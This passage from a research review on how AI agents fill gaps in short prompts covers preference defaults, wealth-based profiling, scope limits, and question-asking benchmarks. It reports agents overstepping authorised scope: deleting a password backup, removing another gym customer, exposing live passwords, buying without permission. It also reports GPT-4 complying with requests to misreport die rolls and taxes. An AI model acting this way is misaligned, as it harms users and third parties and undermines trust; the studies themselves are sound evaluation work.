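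The experiment also differs from delegation because the prompt described the choice as one about the model's own portfolio and asked which option it preferred. A model might be more cautious with a client's savings. The main results come from answers given without reasoning. When four of the models reasoned before answering, β rose for two and fell for the other two, and the effect of position became stronger for all four. Agents that reason at length may therefore have quite different defaults from those measured here.

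A principal with enough technical skill can change a default by retraining the model. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion (β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045). On new portfolios, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both fall just outside. The gaps between target and measurement are still far smaller than the differences between models. An investment firm could do this for its clients, but someone who types a two-sentence prompt into a commercial product usually can't.

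### Separating the principal's preferences from the agent's

If an agent books an expensive flight, an observer can't tell from the ticket whether the agent followed the traveller's tastes or its own default. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to tell the two apart using the agent's choices from several sets of options. His model builds on the Luce rule, in which each option has a positive value and the probability of choosing it equals its share of the options' total value.

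In Suleymanov's model, the agent's choices are a mixture of two Luce rules, one based on the human's preferences and the other on the AI's. If u(x) is the human's value for option x, v(x) is the AI's, and α is the weight on the human's preferences, the probability of choosing x from a set S can be written as

P(x | S) = α × u(x) / Σu(y) + (1 − α) × v(x) / Σv(y)

where each sum covers all the options in S. Alignment in this model means the similarity between the human's preferences and the AI's. Suleymanov shows that researchers can generically identify it, meaning that they can work it out except in special cases. This holds in a laboratory, where they observe both the human's and the AI's choices, and in the field, where they see only the AI's.

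An invented example shows how the AI's choices alone can contain this information. Suppose the human gives a cheap flight a value of 8 and a fast flight and a comfortable flight 1 each. The AI gives the comfortable flight 8 and the other two 1 each, and the two rules have equal weight. If only the cheap and fast flights are available, the agent picks the cheap one about 69% of the time, or 2.3 times as often as the fast one. Adding the comfortable flight reduces these shares to 45% and 10%, which raises the ratio to 4.5. A single Luce rule would keep the ratio constant, so the change is evidence of two sets of preferences.

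But a shifting ratio can have other causes. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the ratio shifted when they added an inferior portfolio, even though the prompts contained no principal's preferences. A researcher applying Suleymanov's model to an agent in the field might mistake this kind of instability for a conflict between human and AI. This mistake is less likely with laboratory data because the researcher can also look at what the human chose.

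An agent can also choose badly because its facts are wrong. It might book a nine-hour layover because it misread the timetable, even though it values the traveller's comfort highly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a method that elicits a model's beliefs, estimates its preferences from its choices, and attributes losses to either the beliefs or the preferences. This distinction matters because a more detailed prompt about layovers won't help an agent that misreads the timetable.

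### When the agent knows who is asking

An agent with stored information about a user can guess that person's preferences instead of applying the same default to everyone. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials to test what agents do with such information. Thirteen models recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science, with 200 options in each category.

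The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five characteristics: rich or poor, senior or junior job, good or bad health, stable or disrupted life, and wealthy or poor neighbourhood. In different versions of the test, the agent could look up these details in a profile, infer them from an inbox of ten emails, or do neither. The users made identical requests, such as "Find me a flight". The agent recommended five options, and the researchers compared the options' average price for rich and poor users.

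Eight models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category for which the researchers had reliable data. When agents could look up the user's full profile, the price gap between flights recommended to rich and poor users was $198 with Claude Opus 4.8, $92 with GPT-5.5 and $13 with GPT-5-nano. On average, recommendations for rich users cost $85 more than those made without any personal information, and recommendations for poor users cost $51 less.

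If a user has asked only for a flight, it may be sensible for an agent that knows they are rich to guess that they would pay more for a shorter or more comfortable journey. Richer people often will, and an agent has to use some evidence about the person to work out their unstated standards. But the agent has only replaced the typical traveller with the typical rich traveller, so a millionaire who always flies economy gets worse recommendations than if the agent had known nothing about them.

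The guess is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. For this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the model may take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option suitable for someone with the user's wealth. The models' responses rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else.

Other models followed the same instruction much more closely, with a gap of $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The paper's conclusion that agents override users' preferences "in most cases" therefore seems too strong. In its discussion, the paper also describes the $208 as the extra cost over the cheapest option, but it is the difference between rich and poor users.

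Small gaps are hard to interpret because the agent had to recommend five flights and only one can be the cheapest. An agent might have put the cheapest flight first for everyone and varied only the other four. But this can't explain Gemini's $336 average, because about a quarter of the flights cost less than $200.

A limit of $200 reduced the gap between average prices for rich and poor users more than the word "cheapest" did. The gap fell close to zero for most of the more capable models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was again an exception. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the cheapest flight cost $91, so the averages can't differ by more than $109 if every recommendation respects the limit. A number also leaves less room for interpretation, since $200 is the same amount for every user. But the user still has to know a reasonable price in advance, and the limit doesn't indicate which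 flight under $200 they would prefer.

Withholding information worked only when it removed the direct evidence of wealth. Without the financial part of the profile, the gap for flights almost disappeared. Hiding the user's job left the gap largely intact and sometimes widened it. For health insurance, GPT-5.5's gap grew from $122 to $171 a month when the job was hidden.

Emails had a similar effect, and reading fewer of them could make it stronger. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the other emails dilute the evidence about money. In the two-email version, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials. A user who lets an agent read their inbox to find a meeting time might not expect a tax notice to affect their flight recommendations.

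The size of these effects outside the experiment is uncertain. The invented users were extreme. One tax email listed $847,000 in capital gains, while its counterpart listed an income of $31,400. Real inboxes contain weaker and more mixed evidence. Priyanshu and colleagues also excluded five of the 39 combinations of model and category because the models too often made up options or prices. No real person received the recommendations, so the results don't show who would have been satisfied with them.

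Each trial was a single request with a neutral system prompt that did not forbid profiling the user. Priyanshu and colleagues did not test whether it would work for a user to write "ignore what you know about my income", or for a developer to put a similar rule in the system prompt.

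## How agents treat limits the prompt leaves out

In a case reported from Australia in 2026, a user asked an AI agent to move them up a gym's waiting list, and the agent removed another customer from it. Removing a customer moves up everyone behind them, so this was an effective way to carry out the request. The user hadn't ruled it out, but asking for a better place on the list didn't authorise every way of getting one.

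A limit like this differs from a taste. Suppose u(x) is how much the principal likes the result of an action x, and A is the scope of the task, the set of actions they have authorised. The agent's job is to

choose x to maximise u(x), subject to x ∈ A

An agent that misjudges u, the user's tastes, picks a worse option than it could have, such as a night flight for someone who would have paid more to travel by day. An agent that misjudges A, the set of acceptable actions, can pick an unacceptable action that scores very well on u. Better information about tastes doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because the more certain an agent is that its user badly wants a place at the gym, the stronger its reason to remove whoever is in the way. Tastes trade off against one another, so a large enough saving can make up for a long layover, but the removal would still have been unacceptable if it had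 moved the user up ten places instead of one.

Principals have no right to waive some limits. A traveller can raise their own spending cap, but a gym customer has no right to give away someone else's place, even by explicitly instructing an agent to do so. The implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe cover such cases well, because nearly everyone who uses a gym would recognise the rule.

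Since a September 2025 revision, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has told models to act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. The scope should cover which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money), and when the model must stop for approval. But a two-sentence prompt rarely settles any of this, so a model that follows the Model Spec still has to infer most of the scope from the request.

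### Leaving a limit out on purpose

In the cases so far, the principal left out limits by accident, but sometimes a vague instruction suits the principal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Most used a die-roll task, in which participants privately see the result of a roll, report a number, and earn that many cents. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns 35 cents on average, while one who always reports a six earns 60.

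In the first experiment, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. Participants cheated less often the more of the dishonesty they had to spell out.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to specify | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number reported | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | The number to report for each of the six faces | About 75% |
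| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did, with nearly the same results. Across the two experiments, 12% to 16% of participants who set a goal were honest, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

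Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports without asking for them. The equivalent of the dial in a prompt would be "earn me as much as you can", without the limit "but report the rolls truthfully".

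The dial may exaggerate how many people wanted the machine to lie. Its labels presented accuracy and profit as opposites, although the result held when the researchers used labels that mentioned only profit. People who chose a middle setting may also have meant a vague compromise rather than a decision to cheat on some rolls. But between a third and a half of those who were dishonest with the dial cheated as much as possible.

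In how often people requested cheating, prompts resembled rules more than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote free-form instructions for a human agent and for a language model, then labelled what they had asked for. They labelled about 25% of the instructions as requests to cheat, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Having to put a request into words seems to discourage people from making a dishonest one.

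Other readers judged the instructions differently from the people who wrote them. GPT-4 classified 26% as requests to cheat, and human raters classified 40% that way. Most of the gap between raters and writers concerned partial cheating, which raters saw in 25% of the instructions and writers in only 10%. The writers may have been reluctant to admit what they wanted, or the raters may have read a hint into innocent wording. An agent that reads "try to get me a good bonus" also has to decide whether the user is hinting at cheating.

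The researchers then passed the instructions to agents, including GPT-4 and 975 people who were paid a bonus for following them. When the principal had asked for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and the human agents 42%, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports. In a later study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 followed 61% of the instructions to declare nothing, and human agents followed 26%.

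The human agents often applied a limit that the principal explicitly tried to remove, and gave up a bonus to do so. A principal who wants to cheat therefore faces less resistance from the language model than from a person. An honest principal who forgets to mention honesty has less to worry about, since both kinds of agent overwhelmingly complied with requests for honest reports.

Köbis and colleagues also tested three reminders, placed either in the system prompt or at the end of the principal's instructions. The first was a general statement about fairness and integrity, the second described inaccurate reporting as dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. The third worked best when it came at the end of the principal's instructions. So one sentence can convey the limit if it names the forbidden act, but a principal who hopes to profit from cheating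 won't write one. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

### Doing more than the task required

Coding agents are useful for studying limits that users leave out by accident, because researchers can compare a computer's files before and after a task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which the agent can complete an ordinary request without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when it ran on Sonnet 4.6. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have counted this as a success.

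The researchers ran about 7,500 trials with four agent products and six models. On average, agents did something out of scope in 10.8% of trials.

Qu and colleagues tested how much an explicit limit helps by preparing two versions of each of 76 scenarios, one with a passage headed "Scope of consent" that stated what the user had authorised, and one without it. Claude Code went out of scope more often without the passage with all three models tested. The rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The abstract reports the GLM-4.6 result as one for Claude Code without naming the model, so a reader could easily assume that it came from one of Anthropic's own models.

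The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the full set of scenarios, where the researchers also varied the prompt's style and the folder's contents, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the passage was 21.1% in one set of runs and 6.6% in another. The automatic scoring also flagged some harmless runs. A person who reviewed a sample of 50 agreed with 76% of the flags, and all the mistakes came from one type of scenario.

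Qu and colleagues treat the passage as a flaw in a test, because an agent that can read a list of permissions doesn't need to infer them. The same result is encouraging for someone writing a prompt, since it suggests that agents respect limits more often when they can read them. But the writer has to know which limits matter. Someone who has forgotten that an old backup contains the only copy of their passwords won't know to write "keep the backup".

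The harness made a larger difference than the prompt. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of trials in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing. This caution didn't seem to leave more work unfinished. Across the three models that all four products shared, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code completed 69.9%, although the OpenHands figure excludes trials that ran out of time. Two people who give the same prompt to the same model can therefore face very different risks if they use different harnesses.

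*SNARE* (2026) tested four agents and five models on tasks designed to tempt them to overstep, and 19.51% of its tasks led to out-of-scope actions. In one example, a user asked only to move an old database to a new format, and all four agents exposed the passwords of a live system. This rate shows that such failures are easy to provoke, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen in ordinary use.

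### Acting on the wrong object

A request can also leave unclear what the agent should act on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 69 tasks involved in running software systems, such as deleting old versions of a project or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each request (2,208 in total), varying how clearly it stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the object (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour came from the wording.

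The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness. Agents acted on the wrong object or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. The abstract reports 55.8% to 67.8%, but that range counts only the runs in which the agent took action.

Agents did worst when the request left the object unclear. When the request named the object exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and no broader than necessary. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. An unclear description of the action lowered the share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, probably because an agent that knows which object is meant can often work out what to do with it.

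The 8.6% is not surprising, since no agent could reliably pick the right object from a phrase that fits several. More worryingly, agents often acted anyway when a question would have settled which object was meant. With the vaguest references, they did so in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs.

The damage a mistake could cause made almost no difference to whether agents acted. Pooled across the five combinations, they acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. A cautious assistant would take more care over an irreversible deletion than a trivial one, even if both requests were equally vague. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when an object is ambiguous, whereas a dangerous setting doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

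Naming the object is not always enough, because some actions also affect other objects. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs that involved managing lists of work, but in 77.2% of those that involved infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services. A user may name the alert they want to silence without realising that the agent could silence it by changing a rule that applies to every alert.

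The agents ran with confirmation turned off, so the rates don't apply to a setup in which someone approves each command. But approval may offer less protection than it seems to. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, which could mean that most requests are sensible or that people have stopped reading them.

### Judging an action and taking it

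These failures could mean that agents don't recognise limits or that they recognise them and act anyway. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared these explanations by giving models the same situations first as questions and then as tasks. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

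Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, in one scenario and delete it permanently in the other. In another pair, the agent could move a meeting to 3 pm, and the user has either asked for that change or only asked for a review of the calendar.

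When the ten models judged a proposed action, they clearly recognised whether it fell within the user's request. If the user hadn't asked for the action, the share of answers in favour of acting fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points. The models were much stricter than the three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios. The share of the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the 12 pairs a majority of them would still have let the agent take the unrequested action. Some users would presumably be pleased that the agent had moved the meeting, and others annoyed.

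Models responded less consistently to the consequences of an action. Making the action irreversible reduced the share of answers in favour of acting by between 16.7 and 63.3 points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by up to 65 points for one model and not at all for another. Letting other people see the result had almost no effect. These figures are rough, because more than half of the pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

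The wording of the question also affected how often models chose to act. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five formats that asked for the same decision. Across formats, the rate of acting varied by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. A test in one format may therefore be a poor guide to how cautious a model is in another.

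The models then received the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model checked with the user less often than it had when judging the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

In the dispute over wishes, Barnett's critics distinguished knowing what people want from acting on it. The models' judgments showed more concern for permission than their actions did, which fits that distinction. But unlike the judgment setting, the tasks didn't show the model a proposed action or mention permission, so nothing prompted it to consider whether it needed any. A model might also have avoided the need to ask by choosing a safer action, though probably only occasionally, since models used the tool in question in 60% to 84% of the measured runs, and reviewers judged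 that nearly all the calls they sampled carried out the intended action.

The gap was not due to a general inability to follow rules. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled each case, and their average accuracy across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask was between 97.3% and 100%. All six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. In 17 decisions adapted from an online shop's customer service, none of the three attempted an unauthorised action. However, these cases were much easier than most prompts because someone had already worked out the relevant rule and written it down.

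### Buying without asking

In shopping, such a rule can work for one limit and fail for others. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave 16 models a shopper's history, a request and a candidate product, and recorded whether each model bought the product on its own. They started with a product that suited the shopper, could be returned and had a normal price, then changed mainly one feature at a time. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

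The models treated a stated maximum price as a firm limit. When the product cost 20% more than the maximum, they went ahead with the purchase in only 0.4% of cases. Below the maximum, under neutral or permissive instructions, they went ahead in 91% to 99% of cases, and this rate barely fell as the price approached the maximum. A shopper who sets a maximum of $100 may want to be asked before an agent spends $95, but the models mostly treated prices near the maximum like any other acceptable price.

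Whether models respected limits that require judgment depended more on the wording of the prompt. Suppose a shopper cares about how shoes fit, but the product page doesn't mention fit or the reviews conflict. When the shopper's standing instruction was to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, nearly every model held off buying in nearly every such case. When the instruction was just to buy the best match, the models held off only about 60% of the time on average, and a few almost never did. But the cautious instruction also stopped many purchases that people would have allowed.

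In 60% of the purchases that models made on weak evidence, the same model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting. As in *DelegationBench*, recognising a problem didn't reliably stop the models from acting.

People disagreed about how much freedom the agent should have, even when everything about the product was favourable. In 37 of 63 judgments in that case, they withheld permission to buy it automatically. An agent that buys whenever it is confident the shopper will like the product would overstep for many people. Wheeler and colleagues found similar reservations among some of their survey respondents.

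Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's judgments into a short list of rules, such as asking first if the product can't be returned, and added it to the model's instructions. Without the rules, the models bought the product in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person hadn't authorised an automatic purchase. With them, the rate fell for every model, to between 11% and 48%. But the models also missed 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, compared with 15% without the rules.

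These results, which look much worse than the near-perfect compliance in *DelegationBench*, measure something different. Pochampally's rules settled each case, so any mistake was the model's. The shopping rules summarised dozens of separate judgments, and the researchers compared the model's purchases with the judgments themselves. Some of the remaining unauthorised purchases may therefore have followed the rules where the summary didn't match the person's judgment.

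### Complaints from users

Benchmarks test only the limits their designers thought of. To learn what bothers users, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent did a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 types.

In 15.7% of the cases, the agent failed to respect the boundary of what it may do on its own. It acted outside the task in 7.5% and did something consequential without asking in 4.2%. Only 1.2% were complaints that the agent had asked unnecessarily. One user wanted recommendations on a document and found the agent rewriting it.

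Cases where the agent ignored an explicit instruction made up another 13.0%. Agents evidently don't always respect written limits, despite the high scores for explicit rules in *DelegationBench*. Real tasks are often longer than the benchmark's, and a lot of later text may weaken the effect of an early instruction. Agents may be improving, since the share of complaints about them not following instructions or agreed plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the 18 months covered by the posts.

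These percentages describe what people complain about, not how often agents fail. The posts came from eight AI communities, several of them about coding, and people are more likely to write about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question. When Mittal and colleagues showed examples of the failures to 73 experienced users, the types those users had encountered most often were not the most common ones on Reddit.

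The same users rated the more serious failures as harder to notice. Users can see flattery in an agent's answer, but an agent that turns off a security check may leave no sign of it there. Users therefore have difficulty learning from experience which limits to write down, because they have no reason to rule out a violation they haven't noticed.

### Limits that fit in a sentence

A sentence can convey a limit well if the agent can check its next action against that limit. For example, the agent can check "Spend no more than $200" by comparing two numbers, and "delete only the file called scratch" by comparing two names. "Don't misreport the die rolls" names the forbidden act, whereas "Be honest and fair" leaves the agent to decide what counts as a violation. This may be why the more general reminders worked less well in the die-roll experiments.

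A requirement to check first can cover problems the principal hasn't foreseen. If the traveller to Washington had written "ask me before you pay for anything", they would have had a chance to notice the long layover and the non-refundable fare without anticipating either, because the agent would have had to ask before buying any ticket. That instruction wouldn't have stopped the agent at the gym if removing the other customer cost nothing. "Ask before doing anything that affects other people" might have, but read literally it covers every booking, since each one takes a place that someone else could have had.

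Many important limits are ones the principal is unlikely to write down. The gym user may not have imagined that an agent could remove another customer, or may have thought the rule against it too obvious to mention. The owner of the old backup may not know that it holds the only copy of the passwords. If asked for a longer prompt, either of them would probably add more detail about what they want rather than the missing prohibition.

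Other people can supply some of these limits in advance. A developer can make an agent confirm every permanent deletion, whatever the prompt says, and a gym's booking system can prevent one customer from removing another. But only the shopper can say whether they would want to be consulted about a $95 pair of shoes.

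## Questions, examples, longer instructions and stored profiles

A principal can supply what a short prompt leaves out by answering the agent's questions, showing it examples of their choices, writing longer instructions, or letting it keep a profile of them. For instance, the shopper with the $95 shoes could answer a question about that pair, point to shoes they have bought before, add a line about prices near the maximum, or rely on a record of how often they like the agent to consult them.

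| Method | What the principal does | What the agent receives | Main cost to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers when the agent asks | Answers on points the agent has noticed | Interruptions |
| Examples | Shares past choices or makes some for the purpose | Choices from which it has to infer tastes | Exposure of past behaviour, or time spent judging cases |
| Longer instructions | Writes more before the agent starts | Statements on points the principal thought of | Time spent thinking and writing |
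| Stored profile | Gives an interview or lets the agent keep records | General information that serves many tasks | Privacy, plus the time for any interview |

### When a question is worth the interruption

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. Economists and computer scientists measure this as the value of information. If a is an action, θ is the preference the agent doesn't know, U(a, θ) is how good the action is for a principal with that preference, and c is the cost of interrupting them, then

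Value of asking = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)] − c

where E stands for the average over the preferences the principal might have. The first term is what the principal can expect if the agent learns the preference before choosing. The second is what they can expect from the agent's best guess.

Suppose the agent has found a nonstop flight and a cheaper one with a connection, and estimates a 70% chance that the traveller would prefer the nonstop. Booking the nonstop for someone who prefers the connection is as bad for them as losing $40, and the opposite mistake is as bad as losing $50. Without asking, the agent should book the nonstop, because its expected loss is 0.3 × $40 = $12, compared with 0.7 × $50 = $35 for the connection. A reliable answer from the traveller would remove the $12 loss. If the interruption is as bad for the traveller as losing $2, asking is worth a net $10.

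If the agent were 96% sure about the nonstop, its expected loss would be only $1.60, so it should book without asking. Unreliable answers also make a question less valuable. If the traveller misjudges their own preference 10% of the time, the expected loss after asking is 0.7 × 0.1 × $50 + 0.3 × 0.1 × $40 = $4.70, and the question is worth $5.30 instead of $10.

By this calculation, an agent should ask more questions when mistakes are more serious. If the traveller can cancel for free within a day, a wrong booking may waste a few minutes of their time, whereas a wrong non-refundable booking costs the whole fare. But the agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted about equally often whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a live system.

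The calculation also works only if the agent has noticed the uncertainty. An agent that assumes everyone prefers nonstop flights will calculate, correctly given that belief, that it has no reason to ask.

### Interviews compared with written prompts

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, use a similar trade-off to judge ways of gathering preferences. They look for the method with the lowest weighted sum of two quantities: the time and effort a person spends, and the difference between the model's choices and the person's own. Their experiment was an early direct comparison between interviews by a language model and prompts people wrote themselves.

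Each of the 388 participants was given one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked them yes-or-no questions or open-ended questions, or invented cases for them to judge. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 used the paragraph or the interview to estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each. The main score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer.

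Interviews scored higher than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, although the loaf-of-bread topic had too few participants to rule out chance. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

Six out of ten is a modest advantage, and each combination of topic and method had only 20 to 30 participants. Yes-or-no questions were also the most successful of three formats, so some of their lead may be luck. But even a small advantage would make the interviews worthwhile, since they took users no more effort.

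On the email topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse when it had a participant's paragraph than when it had no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". They had probably described the addresses that came to mind and would have corrected the rule if someone had shown them a university address. GPT-4's questions brought up details that people might overlook, such as subdomains or limits on length. Market researchers' questionnaires have the same advantage over an empty text box.

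If people form preferences while answering, an interviewer could also influence those preferences. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how participants in each group judged the new cases, and found no sign that the interviews had changed people's answers. However, they compared the share of people who said yes, which would stay the same if the interviews moved equal numbers of people in opposite directions.

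### How far one open question can go

Interviews are most useful when a full description of someone's preferences would be very long. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, studied auctions in which people bid on combinations of items. An Apple Pencil may be worth little to a bidder without an iPad, so bidders need to value combinations as well as single items. Six items make 64 possible bundles, counting the empty one.

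Each bidder in the study had a proxy, a program that bid for them and could ask them questions. Established proxies ask what a bundle is worth, or whether the bidder would prefer a different bundle at the current prices. The researchers measured efficiency, the total value of the bundles that bidders received as a share of the highest possible total.

The auctions reached 75% efficiency after about ten exchanges with each bidder when they used the established proxy. They took four exchanges with a proxy that also used a language model to estimate the value of bundles nobody had asked about, and two when that proxy began with one open question about the bidder's preferences.

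Most of the gain came from the language model's estimates. A proxy that used the model only to choose which standard question to ask still needed about ten exchanges. One answer in ordinary language can inform the estimates for all 64 bundles, much as a shared rule lets a short prompt specify many details.

The researchers reduced each estimate by 25% because an overestimate could make a bidder pay more than a bundle was worth to them. They also tested a proxy that began with the language model and gradually switched to the established method. It approximated bidders' values much sooner, but took about ten exchanges longer to learn them exactly. Open questions are therefore better for finding out roughly what someone wants than for settling the last details.

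Two exchanges is probably the fewest that real people would need. All 27 bidders were simulated, and each could answer open questions from a full description of its tastes that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. A person at a charity auction may not have worked out what a second pair of headphones is worth to them. GPT-4o-mini also ran the proxies, so the same model invented the bidders' tastes and guessed them.

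### Asking in the middle of a task

An interview before the work begins can't cover points that arise only during the work. An agent may have no reason to ask about layovers until it searches for flights and finds that the cheapest one has a very long layover. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a test from Scale AI, measured whether agents ask when they run into a gap like this.

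The test has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Human experts removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information from each task. One database task, for example, mentions "quick pit stops" without specifying how short a stop must be to count as quick. An agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by a language model. If a question was about a missing piece of information, the model supplied it. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant.

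The researchers counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When agents had all the details from the start, they solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks and between 67% and 85% of the software tasks, depending on the model. When they had to ask for the missing information, the best of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the software tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5% and 2%.

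*HiL-Dynamics*, Scale AI's follow-up article (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), summarises these results as 80% to 90% with full information and around 30% at best with partial information and a tool for asking questions. Averaging the original paper's figures for the two kinds of task gives a lower best result of about 24%.

Agents ask useful questions more often than these low rates suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing pieces in the database tasks, but it had to obtain every piece to solve a task. If it had an independent 61% chance of obtaining each of four pieces, it would obtain all four in 14% of attempts.

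Guessing also works unusually badly in this benchmark. It includes only tasks that agents solved at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and the missing information had to be something an agent couldn't guess or look up. A traveller's unstated preferences are often close to the agent's defaults, so an agent that books without asking will do much better than these figures suggest.

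Another test supports letting agents ask questions while they work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions about the database tasks but could not access the databases, it obtained only 11% of the missing pieces, compared with 61% with access. Most gaps became apparent only when the agent looked at the data.

Models didn't always ask a question when they noticed a gap. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, Claude noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Pochampally's *DelegationBench* found a similar mismatch between models' judgments and their actions.

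A principal can influence how often an agent asks questions, but the effect depends on the product. Trinh and colleagues tested newer models in commercial harnesses with stronger instructions about asking and an added question tool. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, while Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, went only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded strongly to being told it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

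For a short task, nearly five questions could take longer than writing a better prompt. Trinh and colleagues took the cost of unnecessary questions into account when they trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better ones. Each question earned 0.3 points if it concerned a missing piece and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. These numbers amount to a simple rule about the value of asking. A question gains points on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, since 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. (The model also earned points at the end for the share of missing pieces it had found, which favoured asking a little more.)

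The trained model asked more of the right questions and fewer of the wrong ones, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned something more general than which details database queries usually lack.

### Learning from past choices

Examples of a person's past choices need not take any extra time, because shops, airlines and email accounts already hold them. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, two past choices served the agent about as well as a written prompt, even though a choice between two options carries at most one bit and an average prompt can carry about 240. Most of a prompt's bits may encode its wording, or things the agent would have assumed anyway, while a choice between two suitable lotteries depends directly on the person's attitude to risk.

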